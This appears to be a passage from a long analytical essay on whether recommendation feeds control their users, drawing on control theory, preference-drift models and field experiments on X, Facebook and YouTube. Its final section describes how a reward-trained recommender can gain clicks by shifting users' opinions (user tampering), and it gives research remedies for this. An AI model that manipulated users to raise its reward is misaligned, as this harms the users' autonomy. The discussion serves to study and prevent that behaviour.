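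An extremum seeker also differs from a thermostat in how it handles a disturbance. Hauswirth and colleagues call a disturbance fully rejected if the system still settles at an optimum, whatever the size of the disturbance, even if performance doesn't return to its old level. If the user in the example loses interest and spends 20 minutes less at every setting, the slopes don't change and the best number of notifications is still 6. The controller therefore does nothing, and her time stays at 20 minutes.

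### A user who halves her time

The disturbance test from the previous section can be applied to a feed. A user who spends 60 minutes a day on an app decides to spend 30. If nothing opposes her decision, her use should fall to 30 minutes and stay there.

| Type of system | Response to the drop | Daily use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the user | Adapts to shorter visits | 30 minutes |
| Defends a level of 60, with a gain of 4 | Sends more notifications the further she falls below 60 | 54 minutes |
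| Seeks a maximum | Changes its settings only if others now produce more use | 30 minutes or more |

The middle row uses the thermostat formula. The disturbance is 30 minutes, so the remaining error is 30 / (1 + 4) = 6 minutes, and the system has undone most of her decision.

A system that seeks a maximum may do nothing, as in the example above. But suppose the user has also moved the app off her home screen, so she opens it mainly when a notification arrives. The most productive number of notifications may rise from 6 to 9. The system will find the new number and recover some of her time, even though it has no record of the 60 minutes she used to spend.

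Win-back notifications or a new ordering of posts would count as control if the system used them because her use had dropped and they raised it again. The feed would be following her if it learned that she now wanted a short digest, showed her one and did nothing to keep her longer than half an hour. It is harder to classify a case where her interests have changed and the feed finds posts that suit the new ones, because her use may then rise as a result of better service. On the regulation account, this is still control of her use if the system was responding to the drop, though she might not object to it.

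A return to 54 minutes wouldn't prove control, because habit, boredom and friends who post on the app can also bring her back. To test whether the system contributes, a company could take users who have just cut their use and hide the drop from the system for a random half of them, much like covering a thermostat's sensor. If use recovered more among the users whose drop the system could detect, the system would be opposing their decision to cut back.

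Published work on notifications offers less direct evidence. *Notification Volume Control and Optimization System at Pinterest* (Zhao, Narita and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that chooses how many notifications to send each user, with the goal of increasing long-term engagement. It sent fewer notifications than the system it replaced, and engagement went up, so a burst of messages is not a reliable sign of control. At the language-learning app Duolingo, Yancey and Settles (2020) used a bandit algorithm to choose among reminders and reported 2% better retention of new users. Companies evidently adjust notifications to bring people back, but these results are averages across users and don't show how either system treats someone who is trying to use the app less.

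Audits of the buttons that let people reject a recommendation provide evidence on whether feeds respond to their users. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) used data from 22,722 volunteers to compare people whose rejections reached YouTube with a control group whose rejections did not. "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

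Liu, Wu and Resnick got a very different result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023). They had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then tested ways to remove that topic from the recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the topic's videos from the home page, but had little effect on the recommendations beside a video. The audits may differ because an automated account has a short history and presses the button many times, while a real user has years of viewing history and may press it once. Liu, Wu and Resnick also surveyed American YouTube users and found that 44% did not know the button existed.

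A button that does little gives users a reason to complain, but it isn't evidence that the feed controls anyone. To pass the disturbance test, the feed would have to counteract a user's request, not just ignore it.

### Models in which tastes change too

The examples so far held the user's tastes fixed. Several mathematical models drop this assumption and let each recommendation change what the user likes.

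*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in each item as a number that changes with exposure. The paper calls the process degenerate when interest drifts without limit from where it started. In the main simulation, a recommender shows a user 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. She is more likely to click on items that interest her. Clicking on an item shifts her interest in it by a small amount, and ignoring it shifts her interest equally in the opposite direction.

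In a comparison of five recommenders, the user's interests drifted fastest under one that was given how strongly each item would shift them and chose items accordingly. They drifted second fastest under one that was given the user's exact current interests, then under two bandit algorithms that had to learn from clicks, and slowest under random selection. Under every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five.

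Even random selection produced some drift, because the drift comes from how the model's user reacts to exposure, and the recommender only affects its speed. Jiang and colleagues found that exploring at random and adding new items could slow the drift. A little randomness could also speed it up, though, because it sometimes led the recommender to items that shifted interest faster. When the pool of items grew at a constant rate, the bandits and random selection stopped the degeneration, but the two recommenders with perfect knowledge did not.

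Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a model that is easier to follow by hand. It describes a user's taste and each item as arrows of length 1. Her affinity for an item is the product of the two arrows: multiply the matching components and add the results. After she sees an item, her taste changes by the rule

new taste = old taste + η × affinity × item

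and is then rescaled to length 1. The number η determines how impressionable she is. If she likes an item, her taste moves towards it; if she dislikes it, her taste moves away.

Suppose a user's taste is 0.8 for cooking and 0.6 for politics, η is 0.5, and the feed shows her a purely political item each time. Her affinity for the first item is 0.6, so her politics component rises to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, while her cooking component stays at 0.8. The new arrow has length √(0.8² + 0.9²) = 1.204, and dividing by that length gives 0.66 for cooking and 0.75 for politics.

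| Times shown | Cooking | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.97 |

After one item she prefers politics to cooking, and after four she has little taste for cooking left. If she had started with a mild dislike of politics (−0.6), the same items would have pushed her to an equally strong aversion to it.

In this model, a recommender can please people in the long run almost trivially, by repeatedly showing each user any item that the user likes slightly. The drawback is what Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse, in which users with somewhat different tastes all converge on the nearest available item and lose their differences. This can happen without the whole population splitting into two camps.

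In both models, a user's small leaning produces recommendations that enlarge it, which engineers call positive feedback. A thermostat, by contrast, acts to shrink any departure from its target temperature. A positive feedback loop may harm a user, but it doesn't hold her taste at any chosen value.

Dean and Morgenstern also designed a recommender that does aim at a chosen value. To avoid manipulating the user, it tries to keep her taste where it started. Always showing the item closest to her taste fails, because her taste quickly moves to that item. Mixing items can work. If one item is somewhat more political than her taste and another is equally far towards cooking, showing each half the time makes their pulls cancel on average, provided that the items are not too far apart and that she becomes less impressionable over time. The same method can also move her taste to a different target,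 if the available items allow it. In both cases, the recommender fixes its mix in advance from an estimate of her original taste, so it follows a plan instead of responding to feedback.

How well these models describe real feeds depends on whether people react as the equations assume. Boredom works in the opposite direction, since people often want less of something after seeing too much of it. In a simpler version of the model by Jiang and colleagues, interest settles at a stable level if exposure weakens it slightly. They also point out that interests can't be observed directly, so researchers need a good proxy to test any of this.

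### What a user can still reach

Control could also run the other way, from the user to the feed. On Dennett's 1984 definition, a controller must be able to put a thing into whichever of that thing's normal states the controller wants. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) proposes a measure of a similar ability in users. An item is reachable for a user if some permitted change to her ratings would make the system recommend it. Her amount of recourse is the share of unseen items she can reach, and the difficulty of recourse is the size of the changes needed.

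Some items are unreachable for everyone. In the systems that Dean and colleagues studied, the predicted rating is again a product of two lists of numbers, one for the user and one for the item. If a film's numbers are halfway between those of two other films, its predicted rating is the average of theirs, so it can never beat both. A system that recommends only the top film will never recommend the halfway film to anyone who has not seen the other two, however she changes her ratings.

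They tested the idea on MovieLens, a film recommendation service run by researchers, using 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. In a small model that described each film by 16 numbers, the audit found only about 60% of films available to users who had seen fewer than 100. With 256 or 512 numbers per film, about 99% were available. The audit gives a lower bound on availability, so the small model may have blocked fewer films than this suggests. The blocked films tended to be unpopular, and a film that the system never recommends will gather few new ratings that could make it available.

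Large models can give users less control in another way. If every film is available, a user can reach all of them by freely changing as many suitably different ratings as the model has numbers per film. For a model with 512 numbers per film, that means 512 ratings. When users could react to only five new films, the smaller models gave them more recourse, and five random films gave slightly more than the five with the highest predicted ratings. In this respect, a recommender that shows people only what it expects them to like leaves them less able to correct it.

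Real recommenders often select items partly at random. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, therefore calculate the highest probability with which a user could get a particular item recommended by changing her behaviour. They argue that accuracy and reachability need not conflict. Whether or not chance is included, reachability measures what is possible and gives little information about what people will do. For example, a user who would have to re-rate forty films to be shown one documentary probably won't do it.

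### Barrier-to-Exit

Rakova and Chowdhury proposed a measure of this effort called Barrier-to-Exit, which is meant to approximate how much a user must do before a system recognises that her preferences have changed. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied it to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to test whether changing preferences had become harder.

Rystrøm first measured a user's revealed preference for a category, such as thrillers, in each period. He multiplied each book's rating by its relevance to the category, from 0 to 1, and added up the results. A thriller with relevance 1 rated 4 and a book with relevance 0.5 rated 2 give a score of 4 + 1 = 5. He then set thresholds two standard deviations above and below the user's recent average. A user has changed preference when her score goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one, and the barrier is the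 sum of her scores in between. Scores of 5, 4 and 3 give a barrier of 12, while a single score of 4 gives a barrier of 4.

Rystrøm obtained 84,806 such changes, made by just over 50,000 users, from about 51 million ratings. After adjusting for user activity and for differences between people and categories, he found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over twenty years.

The trend is clear in the data but hard to interpret. The dataset contains ratings but no recommendations, so it can't show what Amazon recommended to anyone before or after a change. Rystrøm notes that Amazon's system probably learns mostly from browsing and purchases, and that people write ratings partly to help other shoppers. A higher barrier might mean that the system was slow to stop making recommendations based on an old interest, or that readers took longer to lose that interest.

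The study can measure a barrier only for active users who completed a change, so its results would exclude a reader whom the system had trapped completely in thrillers, as well as one who switched so abruptly that she had no scores in between. Early data are also sparse, which makes a twenty-year trend harder to estimate. Rystrøm says that he did not find a "smoking gun" for manipulation. He suggests testing recommenders directly with automated accounts, which would at least record what the system recommended after a user changed her mind.

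## How far feeds change what people do and believe

Rystrøm's book ratings could not show what Amazon's recommendations had caused, but researchers can measure a feed's effects by changing it for some people, leaving it alone for others and comparing the two groups. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposed a common quantity for such experiments to estimate, called performative power, which is the largest average change in users' behaviour that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm.

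### A measure that mentions no intention

The calculation starts with a group of users, a kind of behaviour, and a list of changes the company could make. For each possible change, one works out how far each user's behaviour would move from where it is now, and averages those distances. The largest average is the performative power:

P = largest value, over all possible changes f, of the average over users u of E|z_f(u) − z(u)|

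Here z(u) is what user u does under the present algorithm, z_f(u) is what she would do under change f, and E is the expected value, used because people's behaviour is partly random.

Suppose four viewers watch political videos, and the platform could make only two changes.

| Viewer | Minutes a day now | Under change A | Under change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Ben | 20 | 25 | 5 |
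| Carl | 30 | 35 | 45 |
| Dina | 40 | 45 | 25 |
| Average distance from now | – | 5 | 15 |

Change A adds five minutes to everyone's viewing. Change B adds fifteen minutes for two users and subtracts fifteen for the other two, so average viewing stays at 25 minutes. A comparison of group averages would show no effect from B, yet the platform's performative power is 15 minutes.

Experimenters can't observe the same person under two algorithms at once, so they usually compare group averages. Apart from sampling error, the difference between groups can understate how far individuals moved on average, but can't overstate it. An experiment also tests only a few of the changes the company could make. For both reasons, a measured effect is a lower bound on performative power.

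Hardt and colleagues stress that measuring performative power doesn't require knowing what the company wants, how it pursues its objective or whether it succeeds. That makes the measure useful in a dispute about software without aims. But it measures how much a platform could change people, not whether the platform could choose how they change. If every change the platform made scattered users in unpredictable directions, its performative power would be high, but its control on Dennett's 1984 definition would be low.

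The measure also distinguishes two ways a company can improve its results. It can learn, by fitting its model to people as they are, or steer, by picking the model that does best once people have reacted to it. Suppose model A's forecasts are wrong 10% of the time on existing data but only 7% of the time in use, because its recommendations make viewing habits more regular. Model B is wrong 8% of the time in both cases. A company would choose B if it trained on past data, but A if it ran a live experiment. Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little performative power gains little from steering. In their theoretical model, personalisation increases this power and competition reduces it, to zero if two firms offer perfect substitutes. Social networks are poor substitutes for each other when a user's friends are on only one of them.

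### Moving a search result down one place

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) tried to measure performative power for online search. They chose search because of a European competition case in which it was central how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging a page. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

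The researchers built a browser extension that rearranged search results before the page appeared. They personally recruited 85 people, who used it for their ordinary searches from September 2023 to January 2024. For each Google search, the extension randomly showed either the original page or one of six altered versions. The analysis covers 45,625 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell by 19 percentage points, to 24%. Swapping it with the third lowered its share by 27 points. On average, whichever result was first got the most clicks. But Google's top choice got more clicks in first place than its replacements did, so people were responding to relevance as well as position.

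These figures are lower bounds, since Google could demote a page further or surround it with other content. On searches where shopping boxes normally appear, a page lost 66% of its clicks when it dropped one place and had advertisements and boxes added around it. However, users will tolerate only so much decline in the quality of results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small partly because an experiment on Bing during the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week, when the search results became too poor for users.

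A click is also a small decision. Someone looking for a recipe may not care which of two adequate pages she uses, but she has more reason to resist attempts to change her opinion of a war.

### Switching X's algorithm on

The best evidence on opinions comes from the seven-week experiment on X in the summer of 2023, which Gauthier and colleagues ran without X's involvement. They recruited American users through the survey company YouGov, and 4,965 of them completed surveys before and after. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two settings and paid them to stay on it.

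This design yields two experiments. The first measures the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and the second measures the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed.

Switching it on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely people differ). It moved an index of views on policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. A shift of 0.12 would carry a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Some of the individual answers are easier to picture:

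| Users who began on the chronological feed | Stayed on it | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and political views did not change. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed an index of party allegiance and affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party). The University of St.Gallen, where one of the authors works, suggests that views on current issues change more easily and that political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

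To compare the feeds, the researchers asked volunteers to run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts under each setting. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, and liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both. The feeds differed more in who was posting. News organisations supplied 11.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7% in the chronological one, while political activists supplied 27.3%, compared with 21.5%.

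Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry between turning the algorithm on and turning it off to the accounts users followed. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, and following an account also puts its posts into the chronological feed. After the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. A long-standing user who turns the algorithm off therefore still sees posts from the accounts it led her to follow.

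This explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not turn the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people. The two groups had chosen different settings beforehand, and people who deliberately choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithmic one. The result held after the researchers reweighted the groups to match in age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could still explain part of the asymmetry.

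The change also appears to have been mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample is too small to test this reliably. Conservative posts rose only from 52.4% to 54.2% of the political posts they saw, compared with a rise from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, whose views hardly changed. People's receptiveness seems to have mattered more than how much their feeds changed.

### The Meta experiments of 2020

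Before this study, the leading evidence suggested the opposite. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, worked with Meta on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months around the 2020 US election, some of them got a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. Those on Facebook spent about a fifth less time there than people who kept the algorithmic feed. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Yet their political knowledge, their views on issues and their feelings about the other party did not detectably change.

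In a companion experiment, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the number of posts Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. The change had no measurable effect on attitudes either.

The results from Meta and X are compatible. Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when the algorithm is switched off, and Gauthier and colleagues found no political effect from that either. Whether switching it on would have changed minds on Facebook remains unknown. Meta was also changing its ranking during the election period, and Bagchi and colleagues argued in 2024 that its emergency measures against misinformation made the algorithm look better than it normally was.

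Taking people off a platform altogether does have political effects, perhaps because it also removes the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who deactivated Facebook for a 2018 experiment became less polarised. In a similar 2020 experiment, deactivation lowered reported support for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

### Re-ranking hostile posts

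Experiments that replace a whole feed change many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position or number of posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties. Their browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight such attitudes, including support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

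In the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, 1,256 people completed the ten-day study. For the first three days, the experiment left everyone's feed alone. For the next seven, one group had hostile posts pushed far down the feed, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91% compared with a control group. Another group had extra hostile posts inserted, which raised exposure by 23%.

Participants rated their feelings about the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler than theirs. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, with the first running from 0.15 to 4.06. Northeastern University, where one of the authors works, reports that the version published by *Science* in 2025 found a shift of about two degrees each way. Piccardi and colleagues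 compare the effects to roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties.

In surveys inside the feed, how angry people said they felt also changed by about five points on a 100-point scale, but this had faded by the final survey. Nearly three quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X, so it is unlikely that many of them adjusted their answers to suit the researchers.

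Gauthier and colleagues found that X's own algorithm did not change hostility between parties compared with a chronological feed. This experiment tested a different algorithm, which researchers had built to change that hostility, and it did so within a week, so the two results are compatible. Performative power concerns what a platform could do, so this experiment raises the lower bound on X's performative power even though X may never have used its ranking in this way.

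### Slanted video recommendations

Two popular theories hold that YouTube's recommendations cause political harm. One is that they form a filter bubble by offering people more of what they already watch. The other is that they lead people down a rabbit hole of ever more extreme videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both theories in four experiments with 8,883 people, using a site the researchers built to look like YouTube.

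In the first three, each participant watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched for some people, and three did for others. The recommendations came from YouTube's own network, which the researchers had rearranged to produce the slant.

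The slant affected what people watched. Compared with balanced menus, slanted menus led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often. Choosing at random from the slanted menus would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so most of this may reflect which videos were offered. In one group of moderates, slanted menus increased time on the site by 7.3 minutes, and in another they reduced it by 4.9 minutes. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

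Attitudes barely changed. The largest significant effect was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, among moderates who began with a conservative video in one of the minimum-wage experiments. Most estimates were close to zero, although the experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The opening video had a clearer effect on moderates than the slant of the menus that followed it.

The fourth experiment tested for a rabbit-hole effect by showing people sequences of videos that either stayed at the same level of extremity or grew more extreme. Liu and colleagues again found no substantial effect on attitudes. They also analysed YouTube's actual recommendations and found that extreme videos tended to lead to slightly milder ones. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders, finds more evidence that recommenders narrow what people see than that they cut people off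 from everything else.

Liu and colleagues caution that a single session can't reveal the effects of years of viewing, or effects on a few unusually susceptible people. The site also based its menus on the last video watched and never built up a history of each viewer, so the experiments tested a slanted supply of videos rather than a system that learns what works on someone. Research over longer periods is scarce, but Liu and colleagues cite a study by Haroon and others in which more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users were nudged towards balanced news. They watched more of it, but their attitudes did not detectably change.

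### Time, habit and self-control

Effects on how long people use an app are easier to find. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and paid some of them for three weeks to spend less time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than a comparison group's in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Use today therefore seems to increase use later, which economists call a habit.

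Another group received a tool for setting daily limits on their own future use, and their use fell by about 16%. People who already used their phones as much as they thought best would not have needed such a tool. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted a model of habit and temptation to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on the model, unlike the 16%, which comes from directly comparing randomly assigned groups.

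These findings concern whole apps, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from ranking rather than from notifications, friends' messages or having a phone within reach. The Meta experiment isolates ranking better, and there the algorithm accounted for about a fifth of the time participants spent on Facebook.

Other people's presence also keeps users on a platform. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. Students wanted about $59 on average if everyone else stayed, but they would have paid about $28 on average for everyone at their university, themselves included, to give it up together. Someone who stays because her friends are there may regret the hours she spends even if the feed hasn't overcome her self-control.

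### Targets and side effects

Companies tune their rankers to raise engagement, whereas X's published code contains no prediction of what a user thinks about Ukraine. The experimental results can therefore be divided into effects on outcomes the ranking is tuned for, such as time and engagement, and effects on outcomes it isn't shown to be tuned for, such as political opinions.

| Change to the feed | Use of the platform | Political attitudes |
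|---|---|---|
| X's algorithm switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| X's algorithm switched off (Gauthier and colleagues) | Small fall, not significant | No detectable change |
| Facebook's algorithm switched off (Guess and colleagues) | About a fifth less time | No detectable change |
| Fewer hostile posts on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | No significant change | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
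| More hostile posts on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | No significant change | 2.5 degrees cooler to the other party |
| Slanted menus on a YouTube-style site (Liu and colleagues) | Longer in one group, shorter in another | Almost none |

On Facebook, use changed but attitudes did not, while the re-ranking experiment changed attitudes with no detectable change in use. The group that saw extra hostile posts in that experiment did like and repost slightly more, as expected, so a larger study might find a small effect.

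Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If this holds generally, a system that ranks by engagement will promote political posts, including hostile ones. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi interprets the X experiment similarly. He thinks the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which happened to be conservative content at that time and place, and that the change in attitudes may be a by-product.

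A by-product of this kind is influence, but it isn't control in the sense of regulation. A thermostat that heats a room in winter also dries the air, but it has no humidity sensor and won't counteract a humidifier if the owner plugs one in. The same test applies to opinions. Suppose a user whose views have moved to the right changes her mind and starts clicking on liberal posts. A system that ranks by engagement will predict more engagement with liberal posts and show her more of them, whereas a system that regulated her opinions would act to reverse the change.

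Opinions leave traces in the behaviour that platforms record, such as which accounts a person follows. A company could use those traces to measure opinions and tune its ranking for a political result, which would make the change in attitudes a target. Gauthier and colleagues note that effects may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, but their experiment can't show whether an effect was intended, because intended and accidental effects would look the same in the survey answers. They also cite Huszár and colleagues, who found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the company, so the direction of the effect is weak evidence about his aims.

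The system more plausibly regulates use of the app, since it records that use and companies try to raise it. But an increase of 0.14 standard deviations shows only that the algorithm affects engagement. None of these experiments disturbed a user's engagement to see whether the system would restore it.

### Whether the effects are too small for control

The algorithm on X moved opinions by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and party allegiance did not change over seven weeks of daily exposure. If feeds controlled what people believe, as a driver controls which way a car turns, one would expect larger effects on opinion and a change in party allegiance. This is a good argument against the claim that a feed can decide what an individual thinks. Critics of the platforms have three replies, about scale, persistence and differences between users.

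The philosopher Belén Laspra, also writing for Science Media Centre Spain, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about 21% of American adults, or about 54 million people, reported using X. If 5.5% of them changed their answer about the investigations of Trump, that would be about 3 million people. The true number is probably lower, because the experiment found this effect among active users who had chosen the chronological feed, and most of X's users were already using the algorithmic one.

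Affecting many people makes an influence important, but doesn't make it control. However, a company that could reliably move an average up or down would control the average, even without controlling any one person. Similarly, a casino can't choose where the ball lands on any spin of the wheel, but it can set its takings over a million spins quite precisely by changing the odds. The re-ranking experiment offers some support for the idea that a company could control an average, because it moved feelings in both directions. The two results are less than five degrees apart on a 100-degree scale, so the range a company could choose from looks narrow, at least after one week.

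The range of possible effects could widen over time. A user who follows an activist because of one week's recommendations keeps seeing that activist's posts, and small shifts might add up over years. They might also level off once the most receptive people have shifted, or fade when the news changes. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist who commented on the X study for Science Media Centre Spain, says nobody yet knows whether the effect grows or weakens with time.

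Averages can also hide large differences between people, as change B did in the table of four viewers. A mean shift of 0.12 standard deviations could come from the feed moving everyone by 0.12, or from a large effect of 1.2 on one person in ten and none on the rest. There are signs that Republicans and independents moved and Democrats didn't, which suggests the effect was somewhat uneven, but a sample of 1,206 people is too small to show how uneven.

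## When training rewards a system for changing its users

A feed can change people's opinions as a by-product of ranking for engagement. In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on the risks of AI, Stuart Russell describes the more worrying possibility that a system maximising clicks can gain by making its users more predictable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes a talk from the same year in which Russell explained that reinforcement learning changes the state of the world to maximise its reward, and "the state of the world in this case is your brain".

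Predictable users don't necessarily click more, since a person who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable. But making a user more predictable can increase clicks when the system can't tell which of several things she wants. Suppose she wants to read about gardening on half of days and cooking on the other half, and the system can't tell which kind of day it is. Its top post then gets a click half the time. If she lost interest in cooking and wanted to read about gardening every day, the top post could get a click every time.

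For Russell's hypothesis to be true, recommendations must change what people want, and some of those changes must produce more clicks later. Training must also give the system credit for the later clicks, and the system must find a way of recommending that earns them. There is evidence from real people for the first condition. Besides the field experiments on opinions, *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) describes a laboratory study in which a recommender's cues shifted listeners' ratings of songs, particularly when they trusted the system. Most of the evidence on the other conditions comes from mathematics and simulation.

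### Fewer clicks now, more clicks later

Suppose a recommender shows a user two posts, one after the other. She clicks on a neutral post with probability 0.5. A polarising post appeals to her less, so she clicks on it with probability 0.3, but reading it raises the probability that she clicks on the next post to 0.8.

| First post | Chance of first click | Chance of second click | Expected clicks |
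|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Polarising | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A myopic system, whose training counts only the immediate response to each recommendation, compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows the neutral post. A planner, whose training counts the total, shows the polarising post first. The planner needs no concept of polarisation; it only needs to have learned that this order of posts brings more clicks.

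The planner's choice depends on how much later clicks count. With the discount factor γ from the first section, the neutral post scores 0.5 + 0.5γ and the polarising one 0.3 + 0.8γ, so the planner chooses the polarising post only if γ is above two thirds. The choice also depends on how long the effect lasts. If the polarising post raised later click probabilities only from 0.5 to 0.55, it would not be worth showing before one further post, but it would be before ten, because it would bring 0.3 + 5.5 = 5.8 clicks instead of 5.5. A system that plans far ahead can therefore gain from small changes in its users.

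### Instrumental control incentives

In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues give a general method for finding such incentives. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. One node is the decision (which posts to show), another is the score (the number of clicks), and the rest are facts about the world, such as the user's opinions. They call the recommender an agent, but the method needs only a decision and a score. Whether having an incentive makes a system an agent is a separate question.

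A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the score. For a feed to have such an incentive on a user's opinion, its recommendations must affect the opinion, and the opinion must affect her clicks. The opinions she held before she opened the app also affect her clicks, but no post can change them, so there is no such incentive on them. There is also no such incentive on something that posts affect but that doesn't affect clicks. Any change to it is a side effect, even if every optimal way of recommending produces that change.

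The exact definition uses a counterfactual. Take the best available policy, and let the opinion alone change to what it would have been after a different decision. There is an incentive on the opinion if this changes the expected score under every optimal policy:

E[score with the opinion from the other decision] ≠ E[score]

In the two-post example, the best policy shows the polarising post and gets 1.1 expected clicks. If we keep the first click at 0.3 but give the user the opinion she would have had after a neutral post, the total falls to 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Because the totals differ, there is an incentive to influence her opinion.

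Under this definition, a system can have an instrumental control incentive on people's opinions even when its best policy leaves those opinions alone. Suppose the polarising post raised the chance of the second click only to 0.6. Showing it would bring 0.9 clicks on average, so the best policy would be to show the neutral post. But if her opinion could change in the same way while she was shown the neutral post, the total would be 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the system still has the incentive.

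Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams can't compare the strengths of different incentives, and that an analyst has to know the causal relationships before drawing a diagram. The method is more informative when the diagram has no chain of arrows, because the analyst can then rule out the incentive without any numbers.

### Scoring clicks from the user's original opinions

Everitt and colleagues propose a way to remove the incentive. The company trains a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewards the recommender for the clicks this model predicts rather than the clicks it actually gets. In the example, the second click now counts as 0.5 whatever the first post was. The polarising post scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and the neutral one scores 1.0, so even a planner shows the neutral post. Posts may still change the user's opinion, but the system no longer gains from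 the change.

The remedy works only if the predictions leave out the effects of earlier posts. If the model learned from people who had already read a series of polarising posts, its predictions would reflect the opinions those posts produced. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict clicks on posts offered individually, and Carey and colleagues suggest showing each user only one post. Carey and colleagues also warn about proxies. For example, if the score also counted time on the app and angry people stayed longer, the system could still raise its score by making people angry, and the posts that angered them might also change their opinions.

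There is also a practical objection, which Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) raise in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, first released in 2021. People's interests also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. If a user became interested in politics on her own, a system that scored posts by her old tastes would keep showing her too few posts about it. To update the model without reintroducing the incentive, the company would have to separate changes the feed caused from other changes.

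### Selection among myopic systems

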